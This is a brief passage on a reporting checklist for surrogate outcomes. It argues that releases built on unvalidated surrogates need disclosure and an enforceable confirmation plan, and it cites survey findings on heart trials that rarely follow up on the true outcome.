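The checklist doesn't require a valid surrogate. A laboratory could complete it by admitting that it has no evidence of validity, and readers would then know that the release is based on a plausible guess. The plan to confirm the result needs a deadline and someone who can enforce it. Manyara and colleagues cite a survey of heart trials with surrogate outcomes in which only 27 percent led to a later trial that measured the true outcome. They also searched for a published trial whose investigators had properly told participants about the surrogate, but found none.
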